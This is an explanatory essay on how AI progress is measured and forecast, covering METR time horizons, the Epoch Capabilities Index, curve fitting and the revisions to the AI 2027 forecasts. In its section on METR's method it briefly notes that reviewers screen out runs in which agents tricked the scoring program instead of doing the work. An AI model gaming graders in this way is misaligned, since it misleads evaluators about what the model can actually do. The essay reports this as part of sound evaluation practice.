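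The harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test, can matter as much to its score as a new generation of models. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare companies' models on equal terms. It also gave Astra a score of 99.9% with another harness that included OpenAI-designed features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

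The lower score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, and the higher one for judging what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's software. But a forecaster who had given a 90% chance that the best score would pass 80% by the end of September would get a Brier score of 0.01 if results from the company's harness counted and 0.81 if they didn't.

Changing a test's time limit can even reverse its result. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high. Margondai and colleagues take these figures from Stanford's AI Index. The agents are now old, but the point about time limits still holds.

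Forecasters can also start from the wrong baseline if they mix results from different testers. Around the start of 2025, OpenAI claimed that o3 could solve about 25% of FrontierMath's problems. Bengio and colleagues, who probably left out OpenAI's result, put the best score at about 10% at the beginning of that year and 25% in October. Their figures show a large gain over those months, but a forecaster who started from OpenAI's claim would see almost none.

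### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon avoids part of the saturation problem by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale, based on how long they take a person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. The study covered models from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. No single benchmark spanned that range, so METR combined three, one of which consists of 66 small software tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds.

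METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the length of a task. METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. These people average about five years of relevant experience. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so two successful attempts of two and eight hours give a task length of four hours. For some tasks, it lacks reliable human times and uses expert estimates or times from quality checks instead.

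An AI agent then attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR next fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success *p* on a task of length *t*. The curve can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%, which works out as *h*/4^(1/β).

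If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β is 1, for example, the curve gives these chances:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 20% |

The 80% horizon is then three hours, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Real models are often close to this ratio, and Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis in which the 80% horizon is about four times shorter. But the ratio is sensitive to the slope, and with a β of 0.6 the 80% horizon would be only a tenth of the 50% horizon. The method can't measure 99% horizons. METR would need many more tasks to estimate them, and if even 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any task length.

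A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original scale. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

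### How long does a task take a person?

Much of the uncertainty comes from the human times. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes a task in METR's collection that involves writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones, with a recorded human time of 23 hours and 37 minutes. That figure is less precise than it looks, because another programmer might need half as long or twice as long, and someone who already knew the payment system could be quicker still. METR expects its times to be too long for experts familiar with the work, and suggests treating them as times for a new employee or a freelancer.

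Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. If three people try a task and only the fastest finishes, the recorded time makes the task look easier than it is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that accounting for the failures would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. Both estimates come from a forum post, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, so the numbers need checking. But the basic objection is sound, because METR's analysis treats uncertain human times as exact.

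Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. He objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, and that a computer can score every task. Few of the tasks penalise mistakes, and none require working with anyone else. METR has said much the same about how unrealistic its tasks are. These objections are a good reason not to treat a horizon as a measure of employable skill, but they don't make the series useless for comparing models on this kind of task.

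METR's formula also assumes that difficulty rises equally with every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without that assumption. He found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. His version was also more accurate than METR's at predicting results it had not been fitted to.

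METR's horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1, and most of that range is the flat stretch that Fithian found. So this tenfold rise probably needed a smaller improvement in ability than a tenfold rise from 40 minutes would.

### Above 16 hours

METR can measure a model well only if the model fails at some tasks and succeeds at others. By early 2026, there were few tasks left that the best models failed. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of five to 66 hours. The estimate was twice the one for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and helped create the impression that AI progress was speeding up. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models, but that nobody could tell how much better.

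METR had already tried to extend the scale in January 2026 by introducing a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). This update raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and changed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated.

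An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, says only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

Five tasks give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Suppose a model can do exactly half of all 16-hour tasks, and either always succeeds or always fails at any particular one. If five are chosen at random, it has about a 19% chance of solving at least four and the same chance of solving at most one. So more than a third of the time, its measured success rate will be either at least 80% or at most 20%. Repeating each task six times wouldn't help, because the model would get the same result every time.

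Technical choices in the curve fitting also matter more when a model solves nearly every task. There are then few results to indicate where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

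These revisions can make it look as if a model has changed when it hasn't. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. The new set of tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours and 34 minutes in January 2026, and Lee gave it as three hours in April, after the correction. A forecaster who compared the first figure with a newer model's result on the new tasks would have overestimated the progress between the two models.

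The record also has gaps among the most capable models. METR publishes a time horizon only when it is confident in the estimate, and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. In early September, its page still had no figures for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR did release an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but said the result was not robust. If the most capable models are the hardest to measure, a chart of reliable results will tend to leave out the models forecasters most want to know about.

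METR has since put more weight on other evidence. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) tested it, mainly to find out whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR had ten working days of access and used five tasks, including a research competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual reasoning.

On 20 November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on work that required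 judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The new tasks may postpone saturation, but they are harder to score precisely. A computer can check whether code runs, but METR's researchers had to judge whether an evaluation was useful, and other researchers might have disagreed. Very long tasks also take a lot of work to time. If five people each work on a 200-hour task, one point on the chart requires 1,000 hours of work.

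### Joining many benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes a different approach to saturation, by connecting old tests to new ones. It uses a statistical model similar to those behind some school exams, in which each AI model has a capability *C* and each benchmark has a difficulty *D*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all of these values together, so that the predicted scores match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

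Two models can then share a scale even if they never took the same test. Suppose models A and B both took an old benchmark, and models B and C both took a newer one. The old benchmark gives the gap between A and B, the newer one gives the gap between B and C, and the sum is the gap between A and C. The errors also accumulate. If each gap has a typical error of two points and the errors are independent, the combined gap has a typical error of about 2.8. The actual index has many overlapping tests, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

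Saturated tests do little to separate the models at the top of the index. If *a* is 0.1, a model 40 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 98.2%, and one 50 points above it should score 99.3%. A few faulty questions could easily hide that difference. The positions of the newest models therefore depend mostly on a small number of very hard benchmarks, such as advanced mathematics tests, and a model that is unusually good at those can rank higher than its other abilities would justify. Costa also cites simulations in which this type of statistical model gave unstable rankings when there were few AI models or they were closely related.

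Different versions of the index can show different rates of progress. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI is improving faster than the rest of the field.

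Some forecasters estimate horizons that METR can no longer measure by using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five ECI points. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reproduces Benjamin Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam thinks such figures greatly exaggerate what agents manage in real work.

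Converting an ECI score into a time horizon magnifies modest errors. The 90% interval around Claude Fable 5's ECI score is 6.5 points wide, and the top of the interval implies a horizon about 2.5 times as long as the bottom. The relationship between score and horizon may also have changed. It comes from models that METR could measure, and nobody can check it on the stronger models, where forecasters need it most.

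OpenAI proposed comparing companies by the loss of their base models. That would avoid running out of questions, since loss is measured on text instead of a set of problems. But the companies would still need a shared test set, and thezvi notes that OpenAI admitted its own set was small.

### An audit of the record

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data. He could not connect the measurements without strong assumptions, so he audited the data instead. He wrote the paper alone and released it as a preprint with an invitation to comment. Its conclusions therefore deserve more caution than those of a peer-reviewed study.

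His sample runs to 12 August 2026 and contains 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions. Of the systems, 27 are closed, meaning the developer keeps the model's parameters private, and 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. He also recorded 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections. He chose the systems for his planned analysis, so the percentages describe only this sample.

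The first bottleneck he found is that the public record rarely has both the inputs and the results for the same system. All 35 open-weight systems have an estimate of training compute, but none has a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a horizon, but 19 lack a compute estimate, including every one from 2026. Only seven systems have both figures, so a plot of horizon against training compute can include only those seven. Newer systems are missing because their developers stopped publishing the inputs.

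The second bottleneck is the link between versions of a test. Seven systems had results on both METR's original tasks and Time Horizon 1.1. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of the two sets of horizons and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor. With a slope of 1.206, a model whose horizon was 10 times another's on the old version would have one about 16 times as long on the new version, so the same models would appear to have improved faster.

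MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU, can appear either to shift every model's score equally or to stretch the differences between models, depending on a choice of scale that most readers would never notice. Across six systems scored on both tests, the slope was 0.976 with log-odds, which suggests a shift, but 1.312 with ordinary percentages and 1.984 with logarithms of the scores, which suggests stretching. MMLU-Pro also changes the questions and demands more reasoning, so this comparison is a stress test, not a true conversion between versions.

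Both samples were too small to detect modest distortions. They had an 80% chance of revealing a slope that differed from 1 by about 25%. Costa estimates that researchers would need roughly 23 to 31 shared systems to detect a 10% difference as reliably. His method also treats the old scores as exact, although they contain errors too.

The third bottleneck is that most of the numbers come from one source. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%. Although the record draws on 16 sources, Costa calculates that it is about as diverse as one with 1.85 equally large sources. If METR misjudged how long its tasks take people, the mistake could affect all 52 results. The concentration partly reflects Costa's choice of records, since he was looking for systems with time horizons. Still, many forecasts rely on METR's chart, and few other organisations have measured the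 same models for long enough to check it.

### What forecasters can still infer

A steady error distorts a trend less than it distorts individual values. If every horizon is 2.3 times too high, the line on a logarithmic chart moves up but keeps its slope. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even though the horizons changed much more. An error of 2.3 times would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by about 1.2 doublings, or around five months if horizons double every four months. That is tolerable for a forecast several years ahead.

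Errors that change with task length are more serious. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. The measured horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the real trend would be steeper than the measured one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. Costa's result on the two versions of the task set also suggests that the measured slope may be unreliable, because changing the version altered the gaps between models as well as their overall level.

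A saturated test can still show that some forecasts were too low. The result for Mythos Preview makes a horizon below about eight hours unlikely, so it counts against anyone who confidently expected two or three hours by spring 2026. But it is little help in judging a forecast of 40 hours. Underestimates of progress are therefore easier to detect than overestimates, and a record based on such tests will tend to make forecasters' errors look more one-sided than they are.

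New questions are the best protection against leaked answers. Margondai and colleagues give particular weight to the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are new each year. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42, after experts had translated the problems into formal language and the systems had worked on them for days. In 2025, its Gemini Deep Think scored 35 working from the ordinary text within the human time limit, and the organisers certified the result. A change in conditions would normally make the scores hard to compare, but the 2025 conditions were stricter, so the seven-point gain, if anything, understates the improvement.

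## Why do forecasters draw different futures from the same data?

Forecasters can agree on every published score and still disagree by years about when models will reach a given capability, because they have to choose which curve to fit to the scores and which older scores to include.

### From 16 hours to a working month

Suppose the best model has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, the minimum that METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview. To reach a working month, or 167 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 10.4, which takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂ 10.4). A forecaster estimates how long this will take by multiplying 3.4 by the time each doubling takes.

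| Doubling time | Basis | Days to a working month | Date, counting from 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Roughly the seven months METR first reported for 2019 onwards | 700 | March 2028 |
| 122 days | The four months METR identified as a possible new rate in 2024 | 413 | May 2027 |
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 figure for models since 2024 | 301 | February 2027 |

The first and last rows are more than a year apart, mainly because one includes models from 2019 onward and the other only those from 2024 onward. Both choices are defensible, since a longer series averages out lucky results and a shorter one is better if something changed in 2024. So even a forecaster who only wants to continue the trend has to choose which years to fit. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the "continuation of trend" figures he published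 in March 2025 for the end of 2026 were too low.

The starting point matters nearly as much. METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. With a doubling time of 122 days, reaching a working month would take 524 days from the bottom of that interval and 195 days from the top. At 80% reliability, the model's horizon was only about four hours, according to Naam, so reaching a working month would take 5.4 doublings, or 657 days. Anthropic began using the model internally six weeks before its release on 7 April, and counting from then would make every forecast in the table six weeks earlier.

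### Three shapes of growth

All of these sums assume that the doubling time stays the same. In that case the horizon after *t* days is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ · 2^(*t*/*T*),

where *h*₀ is today's horizon and *T* is the doubling time. This is exponential growth, and it makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

Growth might also accelerate. Suppose each doubling takes only a fraction *r* of the time the previous one took. The first *n* doublings then take

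*T*(1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)

days. If the first takes 122 days and *r* is 0.9, the horizon reaches a working month after 366 days instead of 413, a difference of less than seven weeks. Ten doublings, which would bring it to about eight working years, take 795 days instead of 1,220. By day 1,220, the accelerating formula gives an infinite horizon.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a reason to expect an infinite horizon in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). If AI systems eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, no finite horizon will describe them, so the trend must steepen at some point, though this argument doesn't establish when. The group also expects AI to speed up its own development, which would bend the trend upwards. Shortages of chips, money, energy or skilled staff could bend it downwards.

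If growth levels off, the usual formula is the logistic or sigmoid curve,

*h*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))),

where *L* is the ceiling, *m* is the date at which the horizon reaches half of it, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. Well before the midpoint this curve is almost exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/*k*. A forecaster who mistook it for an exponential would be wrong by the following amounts.

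| Position on the curve | Exponential forecast divided by the true value |
|---|---|
| Four doubling times before the midpoint | 1.06 |
| Two before | 1.25 |
| At the midpoint | 2 |
| Two after | 5 |
| Four after | 17 |

The top of METR's interval for Mythos Preview is 6.5 times the bottom, so a single measurement is too imprecise to reveal even the twofold gap at the midpoint. Measurements of several models together would reveal it sooner if their errors were independent. The early part of an accelerating curve is just as hard to recognise, because a difference of seven weeks is about the usual time between record-setting models.

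### Two tests for acceleration

One way to choose between curves is to hide the later data and see which curve predicts them best. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with eight curves. In the formulas, *y* is a model's score, *t* is time in years, and the other letters are constants to be estimated.

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models and one for the rest |
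| Line with an optional bend | At most one change of slope |
| Line with slow acceleration | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models, measured the curve's errors on later ones, then added one more data point and repeated the test. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It tested them on the ECI, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. It took the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth.

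The first three measures had clearly accelerated, and the two separate lines predicted them best overall. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for those limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The measures that accelerated mostly tested mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the finding may not extend to other work.

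The test did not show how fast progress will be. Several accelerating curves did almost as well as the best one on each measure, and curves that nearly match for six months can be far apart after three years. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the test provides little evidence about whether growth will eventually level off.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for acceleration by applying the method behind the ECI to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On their scale, the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

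They then asked how well a forecaster would have done in September 2024 by extending the trend in a straight line. The forecast was slightly too low over the following year. They had deliberately picked a difficult date, just as OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and reasoning models set every later record in their data. A slight underestimate is a good result for a forecast that didn't account for the biggest technical change of the period.

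A search for a bend in the same data placed it in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. Small differences in slope become large when forecasters convert them into time horizons. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, each extra unit multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. Two forecasters who extrapolated the two slopes for three years would therefore get horizons that differed by a factor of about 42.

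The slope had risen 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues had set for an acceleration. When they ran the method on artificial data, it usually found a real doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases with no acceleration. If there was a 20% chance beforehand that progress had accelerated, and the method never missed a real case, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

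### The case for levelling off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's results support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. METR had tried a sigmoid curve and found a midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to the 15 record-setting models up to November 2025 and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025.

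The two sides measured error differently, which probably explains some of this disagreement. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts equally at every length. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. A 20% miss is 12 seconds on a one-minute horizon and 24 minutes on a two-hour one, so the second miss counts 14,400 times as much when squared. The newest few models therefore largely determined their curve. Its error was 27 on their measure, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but they accept that this comparison is unfair because METR fitted its curve to a different target.

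They also scored each curve on the same models they had used to fit it. A curve with more adjustable constants has an advantage in such a test, whether or not it predicts anything. With 15 models, they had too little data to hold some back for testing. They say they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they still consider continued exponential growth plausible.

Later models have gone well past their simple sigmoid curve. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint of theirs. If the curve passed close to GPT-5's time horizon, which was then measured at 2 hours and 17 minutes, its ceiling was below about 4.6 hours. METR's newer tasks raised GPT-5's measured horizon to at most 3 hours and 34 minutes, which would put the ceiling at about seven hours. Even the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview's horizon, 8.5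 hours, is higher than that.

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two sigmoid curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. They estimated that the first curve had passed its midpoint in November 2024 and that the second would do so in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, so the strong models of early 2026 are not evidence against it. METR has had trouble measuring the best models since then, but in November it still found exponential improvement in some abilities. This improvement is some evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, though a few months is a short time to detect one.

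The paper's most useful result for forecasters is a proof that multiplying several such curves together gives roughly exponential growth as long as a new technology takes off while the last one levels off. Growth stops when no new technology arrives. On this view, someone who extends the exponential is betting on another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, so the bet isn't unreasonable, but curve fitting can't show whether another that large will come.

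### AI 2027 and its grades

The AI Futures Project has made these choices more openly than most forecasters, and has revised them often. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how a leading company might automate its programming and go on to build superintelligence, all within 2027. The project's forecasts involve several milestones that are easy to confuse:

| Milestone | Meaning |
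|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The term used with *AI 2027*; slightly more demanding than an automated coder |
| Automated coder | The leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

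In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Both had helped write the scenario, so they were grading their own work, but they published every prediction and its result. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. They had also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%.

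The forecasters' grade for their predictions depended on how they averaged the results. Grouping predictions by category gave between 58% and 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. On time horizons, progress was 104% as fast as in a central run of their original forecasting model, but only 66% as fast as in their published curve, which contained an error.

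If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, full coding automation would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. Because Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, they moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Five forecasts in 19 months

The two authors' median dates have moved as follows.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
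|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | About 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (previously about the end of 2028) | 2027 (previously about 2030) |

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its estimate for full coding automation three to five years later, more because of a new forecasting model than because of new facts. The main reason for the later estimate was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Kokotajlo, who chose different settings from Lifland, put his own shift at about two years.

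By April 2026, the forecast dates were getting earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites METR's new task set and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which fitted the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he assumed an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

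A simple calculation can separate the effects of the two changes. With an 80% horizon of two hours today, a working year of 2,000 hours and a constant doubling time, Kokotajlo's old figures imply a wait of about 64 months. The faster doubling time cuts the wait to 46 months, and the lower requirement then cuts it to 40. His full model is more complicated, but most of the shift in his forecast probably came from the measurements, and a smaller part from his impression of one product.

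In August the group added two further methods, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. One extends the leading company's revenue. The other, which the authors prefer, extends "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is *u* today and must reach *U*, the wait is

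*T* · log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a twofold uplift today, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives a date of May 2028. But today's uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in a survey. Putting these values into the formula gives very different dates, even with the other two numbers unchanged.

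| Uplift today | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo was encouraged that three methods, based on time horizons, revenue and uplift, gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker confirmation than three separate studies would provide, since he guessed the main inputs to all three methods, and the AI Futures Project admits that its authors may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. His co-authors had the same methods but were much less sure. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Brendan Halstead reached 90% only by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. Lifland had allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

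### The November revision

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo now expected a superhuman researcher at about the time he had recently expected an automated coder, which comes earlier in their model.

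The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given such a large effect less than a 4% chance of occurring by November.

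Forecasters turned the estimate into a date in several ways, some of which concern "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
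| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November | February 2027 |

Fewer than 4% of the model's simulated futures match METR's estimate, and the last method bases its forecast on those alone. They are unusual in other ways too; in the typical one, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher. Requiring them to also match a smaller effect in May 2026 pushes the date later. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion, so they were partly relying on a model they knew to be faulty. The simpler methods don't have this problem, although one of them gives a date of 2028.

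The forecasters also changed what they compared with *AI 2027*. In August they judged that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, averaged over many indicators. In November they reported that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true, because the scenario may overestimate how fast benchmark scores and company valuations rise and underestimate how fast research is automated, so either comparison alone would be misleading.

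### Learning, or a fragile model?

People who follow evidence should change their minds, sometimes by a lot. If a forecaster starts at probability *p* on a yes-or-no question and handles evidence correctly, the squares of their changes will add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the question resolves. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, that total is 0.25. Moving from 50% to 25%, then to 35% and back to 50%, gives a total of only 0.095. Kokotajlo's probability of full coding automation by the end of 2027 may have followed roughly this path, judging by his medians. Ending up near his first date therefore doesn't prove that he revised too much.

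The reasons for a revision are more informative than its size. New measurements supported the April revision, and anyone who disagreed could check them. The December 2025 revision came more from changes to the forecasting model than from changes in the world, which suggests that another reasonable redesign could also have moved the dates by years. A revision that other people could have predicted is another warning sign, because a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next month should move it now.

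In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi makes this last complaint about November, arguing that anyone who made a major revision had misjudged the earlier evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their research was accelerating. This is partly right, but the companies had an interest in saying so, and it was reasonable to give more weight to outside investigators. thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, because small errors in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a great deal.

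Other critics doubt the evidence. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks it "is missing too much". Naam objects to forecasts built on benchmark time horizons. He estimates that OpenAI's models complete internal research tasks of only about 16 minutes with 80% reliability, while extrapolations from the ECI imply horizons 33 times as long. If that ratio stayed constant, it would delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case the delay could be much longer. His criticism applies less to the November forecast, which relied mainly on estimates of how much AI speeds up research, but those estimates have their own weaknesses.

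The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. It argues that everyone with a view about AI's future makes such guesses, and that publishing a model lets others see them, change them and find the mistakes. It also believes that extending trends has a better record than intuition alone. These are good reasons to publish a model, but a reader could accept all of them and still give little weight to the model's median date.

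Their latest forecast may be hard to score even after 2027. It applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and it depends on whether a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI, a choice companies may never have to make.

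## What do laboratories know that outside forecasters do not?

Outside forecasters usually don't know how good a laboratory's unreleased models are, how much computation its training runs and experiments use, or which research methods are working. METR's study of Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 gives a rough idea of how much these facts would change a forecast. Several forecasters brought their dates forward that November because of an estimate they couldn't fully check, since Anthropic kept much of what METR saw confidential.

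### Unreleased models and private methods

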